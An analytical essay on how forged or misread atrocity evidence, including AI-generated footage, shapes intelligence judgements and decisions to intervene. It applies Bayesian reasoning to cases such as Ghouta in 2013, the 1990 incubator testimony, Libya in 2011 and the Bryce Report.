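Intelligence agencies report how likely a judgement is to be true and how much confidence they have in that estimate, and readers often confuse the two. US analysts express likelihood in fixed phrases. "Likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. Britain has a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, on which "highly likely" means roughly 80–90%. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, defines confidence as the soundness and stability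 of the basis for the estimate. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is.

The 96% in the single-clip example is a likelihood. If analysts don't know whether the false-clip rate is 1% or 30%, that likelihood could be anywhere from 43% to 96%, and they should report low confidence. Footage that nobody has traced to its source should usually lower confidence even when it raises likelihood.

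In a paper based on information up to April 2019, the National Intelligence University, a US government institution that trains analysts, found that agencies used confidence levels inconsistently. They all put most weight on the quality of sources, but only some considered the potential for deception. An agency that does not consider deception could report high confidence in a judgement that depends on forged videos. The flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons contained unexplained confidence levels, according to the same paper.

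### The 2013 assessments of the Ghouta attack

The August 2013 attack on Ghouta, a belt of suburbs near Damascus, is a good test of the model because the US and British governments published their reasoning. Their assessments summarize secret files, so outsiders can see what kinds of evidence the governments had but not all the details.

In these assessments, footage helped to establish that a chemical attack had taken place and helped officials reject the Syrian government's claim that the opposition had staged the event. The US argued that the opposition could not have fabricated so much material, and Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee similarly judged that the footage "would be very difficult to falsify". The committee had asked government and outside experts whether a fake or an opposition attack was possible, and found no credible evidence of either.

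In the model's terms, both governments were arguing that the chance of one group releasing all the videos was tiny. That was reasonable in 2013, because staging a hundred videos would have required hundreds of performers, many of them children, in a dozen places under bombardment. An analyst could not make the same argument today without knowing how many of the videos came from people with no connection to one another.

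French analysts relied more heavily on the footage. The BBC's *Syria conflict*, which compares the three governments' documents, reports that the French did a technical analysis of 47 original videos and estimated at least 281 deaths, with up to 1,500 possible. The British estimated at least 350 deaths, and the Americans 1,429. The Trench's *We All Fall Down Part 1*, a chemical weapons specialist's analysis, traces the French minimum to a count of the dead visible in the videos. Counting bodies on video was a sensible way to find a minimum in 2013, but a forger could now inflate the count.

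The same specialist found that all three assessments seemed to rely mainly on public sources, and that outsiders could not tell how much weight each kind of evidence had carried. Genuine footage also raised doubts. Chemical weapons experts noticed that the convulsions in many clips looked milder than they expected from a high-quality nerve agent, and that unprotected medical staff could work without falling ill. Impure sarin might explain both. Analysts can be wrong about what a real atrocity should look like, and so risk rejecting real footage.

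The argument from mass uploading was still used after 2013. In its *National evaluation* of a 2017 sarin attack in Syria, the French government again rejected the theory that the attack was staged, citing the rush of patients to hospitals and the "simultaneous, massive uploading of videos".

### Ghouta without the footage

Four kinds of evidence remain if the videos are left out: patients, satellite detections, other secret intelligence, and past use of chemical weapons.

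Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that supported the three hospitals, reported the figure of about 3,600 patients and said that 355 of them had died (MSF, 2013). It had worked with medical networks in the area since 2012 and considered them reliable, but the hospitals had supplied the numbers. Four days later, MSF objected to governments' use of its statement. It said that its medical information could not certify the origin of the exposure or show who was responsible, and it asked for an independent investigation.

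The intelligence pointed to the Syrian government. Besides the launches, intercepted conversation and preparations described earlier, the White House reported that a government unit used gas masks on the day of the attack, and that chemical weapons personnel received an order to stop operations that afternoon. Artillery and rocket fire in the following 24 hours was about four times the rate of the previous ten days. Shelling of those suburbs was routine, so the launches and the barrage would be weak evidence without the intercept and the preparations.

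To see what this adds up to, consider three explanations: a government chemical attack, an opposition chemical attack, and no chemical attack at all. Start them at 20%, 5% and 75%. The government's larger starting share reflects its known stockpile and reported past use. Then assign ratios, all of which are guesses:

- The patients are 30 times more likely to appear in hospital reports if there was a chemical attack than if there wasn't. They don't help to show who carried it out.
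- The secret intelligence, counted as one item because the same agencies collected it and outsiders can't inspect it, is 10 times more likely if the government was responsible than under either alternative.
- The footage has a ratio of 90 against staging if fabrication is hard and 3 if it is easy. It also doesn't show who was responsible.

| Evidence counted | Government attack | Opposition attack | No chemical attack |
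|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| Footage only, hard to fabricate | 77% | 19% | 3% |
| Footage only, easy to fabricate | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Patients only | 73% | 18% | 9% |
| Patients and intelligence, no footage | 96% | 2% | 1% |
| Patients, intelligence and easily fabricated footage | 97% | 2% | under 1% |

Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding. Removing the videos but keeping the other evidence lowers the probability of a government attack by about one percentage point. If these guesses are right, the ease of faking videos would not have overturned the US conclusion.

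It would have made more difference to the public, who had no way to check the intelligence. People who disbelieved the intelligence and relied on the patients and the videos would have reached 77% if they thought the videos easy to fake, with nearly one chance in five remaining that the opposition was to blame. Many had reason to be sceptical after Iraq. In *Disappointing Syria Documents* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013), the weapons analyst Jeffrey Lewis complained that the US and British papers contained very little new evidence beyond what anyone with internet access could find. Lewis believed that Syrian forces were guilty and supported a limited strike, so his complaint was about the public case rather than the conclusion.

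The result also depends on the other guesses, and the one about past use is the shakiest. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee stated with the "highest possible level of certainty" that the Syrian government had used lethal chemical weapons on 14 earlier occasions. But in December 2013 the United Nations mission reported that it had not received sufficient or credible information about nine alleged incidents, including one in the Damascus district of Jobar in mid-April. France said that samples from a mid-April attack there had shown sarin. The mission did not have the governments' secret files, and it concluded that chemical weapons had been used in places other than Ghouta. Still, the public record supports a pattern of use less firmly than the British wording implied.

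Without the footage, the probability of a government attack is 96%. It falls to 89% if we ignore past use and give the government and opposition equal starting probabilities of 12.5%. It also falls to 89% if we keep the original starting probabilities but lower the ratio for the intelligence from 10 to 3. With both changes it is 71%, which might justify sanctions but not air strikes, if air strikes require 90%. The case therefore depended far more on the secret intelligence and the record of past use than on the videos.

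The British case was easier to challenge. It cited a "limited but growing body of intelligence", but The Irish Times' *British report on attack is informed speculation* observed that its conclusion rested largely on precedent and on the opposition's presumed inability to carry out such an attack. The committee also admitted seeing no obvious reason for the government to attack on that scale while UN inspectors were in Damascus. The lack of an obvious motive is evidence against guilt, but not strong evidence, because governments at war often act recklessly. US officials suggested that the motive was frustration at failing to clear the suburbs by conventional means.

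Both governments expressed less certainty than the table shows. The Joint Intelligence Committee called government responsibility "highly likely", which is 80–90% on today's British scale. It had high confidence in all its judgements except the one about motive. The White House reported high confidence, which it defined as the strongest position available "short of confirmation", but gave no likelihood for its main finding. It called an opposition attack "highly unlikely".

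Jeffrey Goldberg reported in The Atlantic that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Obama the intelligence on sarin was robust but not a "slam dunk" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2016). The Common Dreams article treats this as an admission that the agencies were unsure who was responsible, but Clapper's words would fit 90% or 95% confidence equally well.

### When each kind of evidence arrived

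Footage was the earliest detailed evidence, with videos circulating within hours of the attack. In *Whose sarin*, published in the London Review of Books, the journalist Seymour Hersh claims that a daily US military intelligence report did not mention nerve gas in Damascus until 23 August. The claim deserves caution because Hersh relied on an unnamed consultant, but it is compatible with the official account. An official explained in the White House briefing that some intelligence arrives in close to real time and some has a built-in delay. Agencies may have collected signs of preparation before the attack but not understood them until afterwards.

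The Joint Intelligence Committee agreed its assessment on 25 August, and Congress received its first full classified assessment a day later. British scientists found traces of sarin on cloth and soil, but they finished too late for the committee to include the result in its paper.

The best evidence that did not depend on footage took almost four weeks to collect and publish. UN inspectors already in Damascus spent two hours in one affected area on 26 August and five and a half hours in others on 28 and 29 August, despite a sniper attack on their convoy. They interviewed more than fifty survivors and health workers, and took 30 samples from the ground and from rocket debris, most of which contained sarin or related chemicals. Tests of blood, urine and hair from 34 survivors showed that almost all had been exposed to sarin. The UN published the results on 16 September and described "clear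 and convincing evidence" that rockets containing sarin had struck the area (United Nations, 2013).

Nobody could have faked this physical evidence by generating video. A hoaxer would have had to put sarin into the blood of dozens of people and contaminate several sites before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors kept their samples in their possession or under seal until the samples reached the laboratories, so later tampering would have been difficult. But their mandate was to establish facts about the use of chemical weapons, and they did not name a perpetrator.

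By the time UN inspectors confirmed that sarin had been used at Ghouta, nearly four weeks after the August 2013 attack, the British parliament had voted against military action and Obama had not ordered a strike. The attack had ended before any government could respond, so waiting did less harm than it would have during a massacre lasting several days, such as Srebrenica, where help arriving four weeks later would have been too late for the victims. US officials argued for strikes on Syria mainly to deter further use of chemical weapons, and strikes delayed by a few weeks would still have had most of that benefit.

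### Limits of the model

All the inputs to the model are guesses. Nobody has recorded how often convincing atrocity clips surface about places where no atrocity happened, and the likelihood ratio for an intercepted conversation depends on details that only a few officials know. Multiplying several guesses can also produce a figure like 96% even when each guess could be off by more than a factor of three. The model is more useful for showing which guess a conclusion depends on than for reaching the conclusion.

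Intelligence agencies have faced this problem before. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an article published by the CIA, describes trials of Bayesian analysis on three problems. The Middle East was the most complex, and its results were less satisfying and impressive than those for the other two. The analysts listed many limitations and had "certain reservations" about whether the method was applicable. But Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, noted that intelligence judgements already contain probabilities, in phrases such as "very likely" and "better than even chance". Analysts who avoid numbers are still estimating probabilities, but in a form that is harder for others to check.

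The model also uses a fixed false-clip rate, but forgers choose when and where to act. They are likely to fake an atrocity where people already expect one. The starting probability is high there, so a single clip could push a government over its threshold. A perpetrator who wants governments to hesitate can release fakes meant to be exposed, so that officials assume a higher false-clip rate the next time.

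Atrocities vary in scale, and a video can exaggerate a real one. For example, soldiers may have killed twelve people in a town where a video appears to show two hundred bodies. A government could then be right that a crime took place but wrong about its scale, which matters because the threshold for military force depends on scale.

Finally, F and M are political judgements that no analyst can calculate. Leaders usually give more weight to the deaths of their own soldiers than to those of foreign civilians, and they may also consider the risk of losing an election. Both raise the threshold. If it reaches 99%, almost any doubt about footage will appear to justify inaction, although the high threshold is the real cause of the inaction.

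## Could fabricated atrocities trigger an intervention?

A forged massacre manipulates a government only if the government would have decided differently without it. For a forgery to bring about air strikes, or something milder such as sanctions, four things have to be true of the same case:

1. Someone gains from foreign intervention, and so has a reason to fabricate or exaggerate an atrocity.
2. The false material reaches leaders before anyone has checked it.
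3. Leaders rely on it.
4. They would have decided differently without it.

Showing that a government would have decided differently without a fabricated story is much harder than showing that someone had a motive to fabricate it, because leaders who have already chosen to act look for atrocity stories to win support. Outsiders have trouble telling whether a leader believed a story or only found it useful.

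### Who gains from an intervention

In economics, moral hazard means that protection against a risk makes people more willing to run it. Drivers with theft insurance may park in less secure places, and a few will arrange the theft of a car they have insured for more than its resale value. Kuperman, in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, a 2008 article on the Balkan wars, argues that the prospect of rescue similarly encourages rebellion by reducing the harm rebels expect and raising their chance of success. Some leaders then take up arms although they know they can't protect their people from the state's revenge. Others attack officials to provoke that revenge, because they expect civilian deaths to bring in outsiders. Kuperman calls this deliberate provocation fraud.

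His main evidence comes from Kosovo, a province of Serbia with a large Albanian majority. The Albanians remained nonviolent for most of the 1990s because they expected a massacre if they rebelled. In early 1998 the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) launched a full-scale rebellion anyway, against forces it had no hope of defeating. Emrush Xhemajli, a KLA commander, said the rebels knew their attacks would have no military value. Dugi Gorani, one of the Albanians' negotiators, told the BBC that everyone realised "the more civilians die, intervention comes nearer". NATO officials insisted in public that they would not become the rebels' air force, but NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999. Belgrade gave up control of the province after 11 weeks.

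The rebels Kuperman describes provoked real killing, and he mentions only in a footnote that groups also have an incentive to exaggerate the toll. The same reasoning applies to fabrication, perhaps more strongly. Provocation works only if the state retaliates, and the retaliation kills the rebels' own villagers. A generated video of a massacre requires no retaliation or deaths, so a commander unwilling to risk villagers' lives might still use one.

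Critics doubt that the insurance comparison fits. In *Some Caution, Please*, Bílková argues that war differs from insurance in important ways and that the theory should consider how likely genocidal violence was in the first place. A group that expects slaughter whatever it does has little to lose by rebelling, even without hope of rescue. Kuperman rejected this explanation for Kosovo because Albanian leaders told him they had believed that Serbia would hold back if they did. But they said this after their side had won, when claiming that everything had gone to plan made them look good. A 1993 press report is better evidence because, almost five years before the rebellion, it described the plan to draw in foreign air power.

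The effect is probably not large in most places. In 1995 data cited by Kuperman, only 22 of 268 disadvantaged ethnic or communal groups, about 8%, were fighting at the level of a mid-level guerrilla campaign or above.

Most of this criticism does not weaken the case for worrying about forgeries. Kuperman has to show that hopes of rescue cause rebellions, which is difficult. A forgery requires only one party with a motive. That party could be a rebel group, a government in exile, a diaspora organisation, a state that would like someone else to fight its enemy, or an official in the intervening government who wants a war. A better objection is that if investigators expose a fake, they will trust that side less when it reports real killings. A group with plenty of genuine footage has good reason not to take that risk, though Kuwait's supporters took a similar one in 1990.

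### How false material gets past the checks

Intelligence agencies employ people to stop false material from reaching leaders as fact. But leaders also watch television, read what friends send them and meet visitors asking for help, and no analyst checks any of that beforehand. An aide who wants to please a president may supply a clip that fits what the president already thinks.

Getting fabricated footage to a leader is not enough to trigger an intervention. Kuperman recounts that Bosnia's Muslim leaders declared independence in 1992 expecting foreigners to protect them, and that the war lasted three and a half years and killed tens of thousands of Muslims before outside intervention tipped the balance. Genuine footage was plentiful. A forger can't be sure that fabricated atrocities would have more effect than the real ones in Bosnia, so forgery is unlikely to work unless the target government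 is already close to acting.

What a government had committed to before fabricated material appeared, how it had responded to similar events with fewer pictures, and whether it changed course once the material turned out to be false all help to show whether the material caused a decision to intervene or was used to justify it. These are only clues, since a leader can have several reasons for a decision and give a different one in public.

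### Timișoara, 1989

In December 1989 Romanian security forces shot protesters in the city of Timișoara, in an uprising that soon brought down the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. About a hundred people died there, but foreign news agencies reported more than 4,000 dead. On 22 December television crews filmed a row of naked corpses in a paupers' cemetery. Reporters mistook the long stitched autopsy cuts on the bodies for signs of torture, but the people had died of ordinary causes. The best-known picture showed a dead baby lying on the body of an unrelated woman whom captions called the mother.

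It isn't clear that anyone planned this as a hoax. Ceaușescu's officials had secretly taken about forty victims from the city's morgue and cremated them in Bucharest, so families were searching for missing bodies. Some of the people who dug up the cemetery probably believed they had found the missing victims.

The images spread worldwide before anyone checked them, and Western ministers talked of outside help. On 24 December the US secretary of state, James Baker, said on television that the United States would not object if the Soviet Union and its allies intervened on the side of the opposition. The French foreign minister, Roland Dumas, also spoke in favour of helping. The Soviet government refused, and one of its officials told the US ambassador that the Americans could have the Brezhnev doctrine, the old Soviet claim to a right to intervene in socialist countries, as a gift.

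The false graves may have made Baker's remark easier to make, but he would have had grounds for it without them. By 24 December gunfire in Bucharest and other cities was killing hundreds of people, and most of the revolution's roughly 1,100 deaths came after Ceaușescu fled. Timișoara is good evidence that false images can mislead the press, but because nobody intervened, it is weak evidence that they can start a war.

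### The incubator testimony, 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. On 10 October, a 15-year-old girl called Nayirah told the Congressional Human Rights Caucus, an informal group of members of Congress, that Iraqi soldiers had taken babies out of incubators in a Kuwaiti hospital and left them to die on the floor. The caucus did not tell the public that she was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States.

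Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm, had arranged her appearance. Its client, Citizens for a Free Kuwait, paid for a $10 million campaign. MERIP's *The News Industry* (1992) describes the group as a front for Kuwait's ruling family. Craig Fuller, who headed the firm, had been George H. W. Bush's chief of staff when Bush was vice president. In focus groups, atrocities, and the incubator story in particular, had been the most effective theme. The firm filmed the hearing and sent the recording to a distributor that served about 700 television stations. Between 35 and 53 million Americans saw parts of it that night.

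The story appeared to have several independent sources. Evacuees had told versions of it since early September, and in December Amnesty International reported that 300 premature babies had died (quoted in Democracy Now!, 2003). A doctor who headed Kuwait's Red Crescent told it to the UN Security Council. But Iraq had closed Kuwait to outsiders, so nobody could check these accounts on the spot, and many of these people were probably passing on the same rumour. After the war an ABC reporter, John Martin, visited the hospitals and found nobody who could describe such a killing. Doctors at the hospital Nayirah had named told human rights investigators that it had 25 to 30 incubators and that the Iraqis had taken none. Kuwait's government then hired private investigators, and Nayirah told them that she had seen one baby outside an incubator, for "no more than a moment".

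The story had some basis in fact. Iraqi troops looted hospitals, and babies died because many doctors and nurses had fled.

The journalist John MacArthur, who revealed Nayirah's identity in January 1992, thinks her story was crucial. In Democracy Now!'s *How False Testimony and a Massive U.S. Propaganda Machine* (2018), he argues that the campaign's backers believed they couldn't sell the war without it, and that it won over members of Congress who would have preferred sanctions or negotiation. The Senate authorised force by 52 votes to 47. Six senators cited the story in speeches for the resolution, according to the 2003 programme, though others count seven. If the story changed three of their votes from no to yes, the resolution would have failed without it, by 49 votes to 50.

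So MacArthur could be right, given the vote count, but it isn't certain that three votes moved, because the reason a senator gave in a speech may not be the one that decided their vote. Tom Lantos, the congressman who co-chaired the caucus and had kept Nayirah's identity secret, argued that without her the media would have focused on something else. There was plenty of real Iraqi brutality to report. The House also passed the resolution, by 250 votes to 183, and 34 members would have had to switch to defeat it there.

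Bush was almost certainly not deceived into war. He sent troops to Saudi Arabia in August, weeks before the first incubator reports. Kuwait's exiled emir told him the story in person at the end of September. On 9 October, the day before Nayirah's testimony, Bush repeated it to reporters and added, "I don't know how many of these tales can be authenticated". He used the story at least ten times in the following weeks. He maintained that he did not need Congress's permission, and by January he had a UN resolution supporting him and about half a million troops in the region.

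The story most likely helped to sell a war that would probably have happened without it. If it manipulated anyone, it was legislators, whose consent Bush wanted. Misleading legislators is a more realistic danger than tricking a president with a video. A leader who has decided on war still has to persuade a parliament, an ally or the Security Council, and any of these may be less sure and have fewer analysts to consult.

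### Benghazi, 2011

In March 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's army advanced on Benghazi, the centre of an uprising against his rule in Libya. On 17 March the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. The next day President Obama warned that many thousands could die, and on 19 March the bombing began. Gaddafi lost power in August, and years of disorder followed in Libya.

Five years later, *Libya* (2016), a report by the British Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee, examined the decision and concluded that the threat to civilians had been overstated. According to The Independent's *Are our MPs really saying we should have left the citizens*, the committee found that the government could not verify the threat and "selectively took elements of Muammar Gaddafi's rhetoric at face value".

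Two academics had told the MPs much the same. In the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence*, Alison Pargeter agreed that the fighting would have been bloody but saw no evidence of a large-scale massacre to come. She pointed out that when Gaddafi spoke of hunting people down street by street, he first named "the bearded ones", meaning Islamist rebels. George Joffé thought the language was blood-curdling but did not match how Gaddafi had behaved in the past. The committee's report also drew on hospital records from Misrata, another rebel city, which listed 257 dead and 949 wounded in February and March 2011. Only 22 women and eight children were among them, which suggests that the army was mostly shooting at fighters.

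False reports circulated too. The MPs cited an Amnesty International investigation from June 2011, which found evidence that rebels in Benghazi had made false claims and manufactured evidence. In February, news channels had reported that Libyan jets were firing on protesters in Tripoli. On 1 March, the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, and the country's most senior military officer, Mike Mullen, told journalists they had no confirmation of this. The checks worked in that case, but the United States went to war less than three weeks later for a different reason.

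That reason was the expected attack on Benghazi. Lord Richards, then the head of Britain's armed forces, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that the operation focused on preventing a massacre there and that the evidence seemed impossible to ignore. In WiredGov's *Government 'unwilling' to learn the lessons of Libya interventions* (2016), the committee's chair, Crispin Blunt, accepted that a desire to protect civilians had driven British policy at first, but criticised ministers for failing to understand what would follow. France may have had more mixed motives. The committee's report repeated an American account in which Nicolas Sarkozy's reasons included Libyan oil and his standing at home.

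Many people reject the MPs' conclusion. H. A. Hellyer, a scholar of the region, wrote in The National's *The imperfect nature of the UK’s Libya report* (2016) that Libyans on both sides had understood what Gaddafi intended. The British government replied that Gaddafi had "the means and motivation to carry out his threats", according to The New Arab's *Britain on the defensive over 'failed Libya intervention'*. The Independent's writer asked whether NATO should have responded to Gaddafi's promise of no mercy by saying it didn't believe him.

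Kuperman, by contrast, argues in the Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* (2013) that the rebels were armed from the start, that Gaddafi did not target civilians, and that NATO's action made the war last about six times as long. His claim about civilians is too strong, since a UN commission found in 2012 that Gaddafi's forces had committed crimes against humanity.

Nobody can now know what would have happened in Benghazi without the bombing. The MPs' strongest point is that ministers did not try very hard to find out at the time. Even so, if ministers expected bombing to save thousands of lives, an unverified threat may have been enough for them to act.

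In Libya, more clearly than in the other cases, the belief that civilians were about to die seems to have changed what Britain and the United States did. But the main evidence for that belief was genuine. Gaddafi had made his threats publicly, through his own state media. Such threats would be hard to forge, because a real broadcast reaches millions of people at once and the speaker can deny a fake one. Forged private orders would be more dangerous, because nobody would expect them to have been broadcast.

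### Khan Shaykhun, 2017

On 4 April 2017, a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, a town in rebel-held northern Syria. Videos showed children struggling to breathe. Less than three days later, US warships fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase where US officials said the attacking aircraft had taken off.

In 2013, Donald Trump urged President Barack Obama not to attack Syria. On 30 March 2017, Trump's ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, told reporters that removing the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, was no longer a priority. On 5 April, Trump said that the attack on children had a big impact on him and that "my attitude toward Syria and Assad has changed very much".

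The footage from Khan Shaykhun was real, so this was not a case of manipulation, but it is still the best evidence that footage of an atrocity can move a leader quickly. President Trump had opposed striking Syria and reversed his position within days. An earlier sarin attack also supports this view. International inspectors later established that Syrian forces had dropped sarin near the town of Latamneh on 30 March 2017, five days before Khan Shaykhun. That attack killed nobody outright and produced little footage, and no government responded with force. However, the difference in deaths may explain the different responses as well as the difference in footage does, and the US government may not have known about the earlier attack.

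The strike also came before the independent findings. The international chemical weapons watchdog announced on 19 April that its laboratories had confirmed sarin or something very like it, and the French government published its evaluation a week later. UN-backed investigators did not blame the Syrian government until October.

A forger could not have produced the same result with a generated video alone, though. Before the missile strike, US officials had tracked the aircraft on radar, and Turkish doctors could examine the bodies of victims who had died after being taken across the border. A video of an attack on a town that no aircraft had approached would have conflicted with the radar record. A fake would have been more dangerous if a plane had bombed the town with ordinary explosives that morning, because the radar record would have matched the video and the forger would have needed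 to fake only the symptoms.

The decision also demanded little of the United States by the standards of war. The Americans warned Russia beforehand, lost nobody, and stopped after a single night. Obama had not ordered a strike after the 2013 Ghouta attack, although it had far more victims and appeared in a hundred videos. He was considering a larger operation and sought a vote in Congress. Presidents can respond differently to similar images, which makes it very hard for a forger to predict what a fake will achieve.

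### The Oval Office, 21 May 2025

On 21 May 2025, Trump met South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, at the White House and confronted him on camera with what he presented as evidence that white farmers were being killed in large numbers. He played a video of white crosses lining a road and said they marked the graves of more than a thousand farmers. The crosses came from a 2020 protest after the murder of a farming couple, and nobody was buried there.

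Trump also held up printed articles. One showed aid workers lifting body bags, and he said, "These are all white farmers that are being buried". The picture was a still from a Reuters video filmed in February in Goma, in eastern Congo, after fighting between the army and the M23 rebels. A conservative American website had used it to illustrate a post about South Africa and Congo. Reuters identified the footage as its own the next day.

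South Africa has a very high murder rate, and some of the victims are white farmers. Police counted about 26,000 murders in 2024, of which 44 were linked to farming communities.

The false material reached Trump unchecked, although a web search could have traced it, and he relied on it in front of a foreign head of state. But he used the footage from Goma to justify a policy he had already adopted. On 7 February he had signed an order that stopped aid to South Africa and offered refuge to Afrikaners, the country's largest white minority, and the first group of 59 had landed on 12 May. After the material was exposed as false, the administration kept the policy and later stayed away from the G20 summit in Johannesburg.

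Years of misleading stories, rather than any single picture, may have produced the belief behind the decision. In August 2018, after a segment on Fox News, Trump had publicly asked his secretary of state to look into the "large scale killing of farmers" in South Africa. This slower kind of influence is difficult to measure, and a search for the one fake that changed a decision would miss it.

### What AI adds

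Kuwait's rulers could afford $10 million and a public relations firm. A small militia or one angry person abroad, who could never have spent that much, can now use AI to produce something that looks like evidence, for the price of a subscription. AI therefore probably does more to increase the number of people who can try to fabricate evidence of an atrocity than to improve the chances of a rich government, which could always try.

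The speed of fabrication matters because leaders can decide to intervene quickly. Trump ordered the 2017 strike within about two and a half days, so a forger who needed a week to stage a scene with actors would have been too late to influence him. A generated clip can appear within an hour, while the first true reports are still confused.

Hill & Knowlton used focus groups to find out which story moved people. With synthetic media, a propagandist can post fifty versions of an invented massacre, see which one spreads, and drop the rest. Many clips of the same invented event can also imitate the agreement between sources that made the incubator story convincing.

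Perhaps the most important change is that a forger can make footage to fit what a leader already believes. The picture from Goma did not fit Trump's claim well, and its owner could recognise it, so the mistake was caught within a day. A generated picture could have shown white victims on a recognisable South African farm, and no news agency would have held an original that exposed it.

Leaders accept fabricated atrocity footage most readily when it agrees with their views, and in those cases they would often have made the same decision without it. A tailored fake is therefore more likely to change the timing or scale of an action, or to win over a doubtful legislator, than to reverse a policy.

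The most valuable part of a successful deception is someone people trust to pass it on, and technology has never supplied that. British propagandists spread stories of bayoneted Belgian babies in the First World War without any footage. The incubator story was a girl's spoken testimony, and it gained most of its authority from Amnesty International, a congressional caucus and a head of state. In Timișoara, journalists lent their credibility to false claims about corpses. The false claim made in the Oval Office relied on a still from a real news video. AI makes it easier to produce a clip, but its maker still needs someone trusted to vouch for it.

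No publicly documented case from 2025 or 2026 shows AI-generated atrocity footage changing a government's decision to intervene abroad. One of the nearest cases involved genuine footage and a domestic decision. In September 2025, Trump ordered troops to Portland, Oregon, after Fox News aired footage of protests there that included clips from 2020. He later said that a call with Oregon's governor had made him wonder whether the television pictures differed from what was happening.

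In December 2025, after a small earthquake, an image online showed a bridge in Lancaster badly damaged. Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, stopped trains over the bridge, inspected it, found nothing wrong and reopened the line about an hour and a half later. The image was apparently made with AI. Network Rail was right to stop the trains, because a short delay does little harm and running a train over a broken bridge could kill many people.

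In foreign policy too, a fake will most likely first affect decisions that are quick and easy to make, such as denouncing an invented massacre or pulling embassy staff out of a city. Kuperman observes that outsiders condemn far more often than they send troops, and even a condemnation can do harm if it encourages rebels to fight on in the hope of stronger support.

The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring. The public did not learn who Nayirah was for 15 months, and MacArthur found out only because he investigated after the war. A government that acted on a generated video in 2026 might not yet know the video was fake, and if it did, it would have little reason to announce it.

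## How exposed falsehoods weaken later warnings

When someone exposes a false atrocity story, officials and the public give less weight to the next claim from a similar source, even if that claim is true. This can harm people who had nothing to do with the false story.

### Discounting a source and disbelieving everyone

Some loss of trust is reasonable. Suppose analysts put the probability of a massacre at 20%, and an exile group then reports one. If the group would report a real massacre 90% of the time and would make the same report 5% of the time when there had been no massacre, the likelihood ratio is 18 and the probability rises to 82%. Now suppose investigators had shown that one of the group's earlier reports was invented, so the analysts put its false-report rate at 10%. The ratio is then 9, and the same report raises the probability only to 69%. A government that required a probability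 of 75% before acting would act in the first case but not in the second.

Analysts who have discounted one source by a definite amount can still give full weight to hospital records or satellite images that have no connection with it, and they can trust the source more if its later reports prove accurate.

Blanket disbelief means giving atrocity reports no weight, whoever makes them. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a 20% probability that a massacre occurred stays at 20% even if ten independent sources report it. Asking people what evidence would change their minds can help show whether they are discounting reports or disbelieving them all.

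Perpetrators also deliberately spread doubt by calling real evidence fake. This probably works better on people who have already fallen for a false story.

### The Bryce Report

After Germany invaded Belgium in August 1914, refugees brought accounts of atrocities to Britain. In September the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, responded to calls for an official inquiry, according to the Western Front Association's *The Truth About German Atrocities?* (2008). Lord Bryce, a former ambassador to Washington, chaired the committee, which published its report in May 1915. Its evidence included about 1,200 unsworn statements, mostly from refugees, and the committee's members did not question the witnesses themselves. One member, Harold Cox, wanted to re-interview some of the witnesses and threatened to resign over it, according to *Committee on Alleged German Outrages*, an encyclopedia article.

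The committee knew that its witnesses might exaggerate or be mistaken. In *The Bryce Report (excerpts)*, its members say they began with doubts but lost them as they examined more evidence. They were impressed that people from different places who had not spoken to one another gave similar accounts. They gave even more weight to German soldiers' diaries, because the soldiers had no reason to invent their own side's crimes.

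Several refugee accounts, like several video clips, are stronger evidence than one if they are independent. But the refugees had heard many of the same rumours, so their accounts were less independent than they looked. As a result, the report mixed real massacres with stories of mutilated children that nobody could later substantiate.

After the First World War, critics used false atrocity stories to discredit other atrocity reports. In 1925 the British foreign secretary accepted that there was no truth in the claim that Germany had boiled soldiers' corpses for fat. Arthur Ponsonby, a British politician, published *Falsehood in War-Time* in 1928, and many readers came to regard the Belgian atrocities as propaganda.

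German troops did kill Belgian civilians in 1914, and the historians John Horne and Alan Kramer later counted about 5,500 deaths. According to the encyclopedia article, research by Jeff Lipkes has "substantively vindicated" the committee's conclusions, although the article also cites a historian who disagrees, John F. Williams. Sceptics between the wars had good reason to reject the mutilation stories but not the reports of massacres.

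### Reports of the Holocaust in 1942

In June 1942 a report from the Bund, a Jewish workers' party in Poland, reached London. It described mass killings across the country, including the murder of tens of thousands of Jews in gas vans at Chelmno. The historian Martin Gilbert, quoted by The Jewish Press (2022), found the report's details precise and accurate. On 30 June, the New York Times ran an article headlined "1,000,000 Jews slain by Nazis", according to About Holocaust's *When and how did the international community learn about the Holocaust*.

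*The Massacre of the Jews* (Fry, 1942) described widespread disbelief in reports of the killings among American officials and opinion leaders. In a Gallup poll in January 1943, only about half of Americans believed that two million Jews had been killed.

The historians Walter Laqueur and Deborah Lipstadt, among others, think that memories of First World War propaganda contributed to this disbelief. Laqueur gives the example of the Daily Telegraph, which reported in March 1916 that Germany's allies had murdered 700,000 Serbs, some of them with gas. The gas story was false. In June 1942 the same newspaper correctly reported that Germans had murdered 700,000 Polish Jews, some of them with gas.

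In August 1943 Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, argued against publicly endorsing reports of gas chambers. They reminded him of the corpse-fat story, which he thought had led people to dismiss true accounts of German crimes. He made the same mistake by doubting the gas chamber reports, which were true. Prejudice may have influenced him as much as the earlier hoax, since he also wrote that Poles, and Jews even more, tended to exaggerate German atrocities.

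Other historians put more weight on secrecy, indifference and hostility to Jews. Richard Breitman emphasises what governments knew and kept secret, and David Wyman stresses antisemitism and opposition to immigration in the United States. David Engel found that the Polish government in exile gave the killing of Jews little prominence in its publicity for most of 1942.

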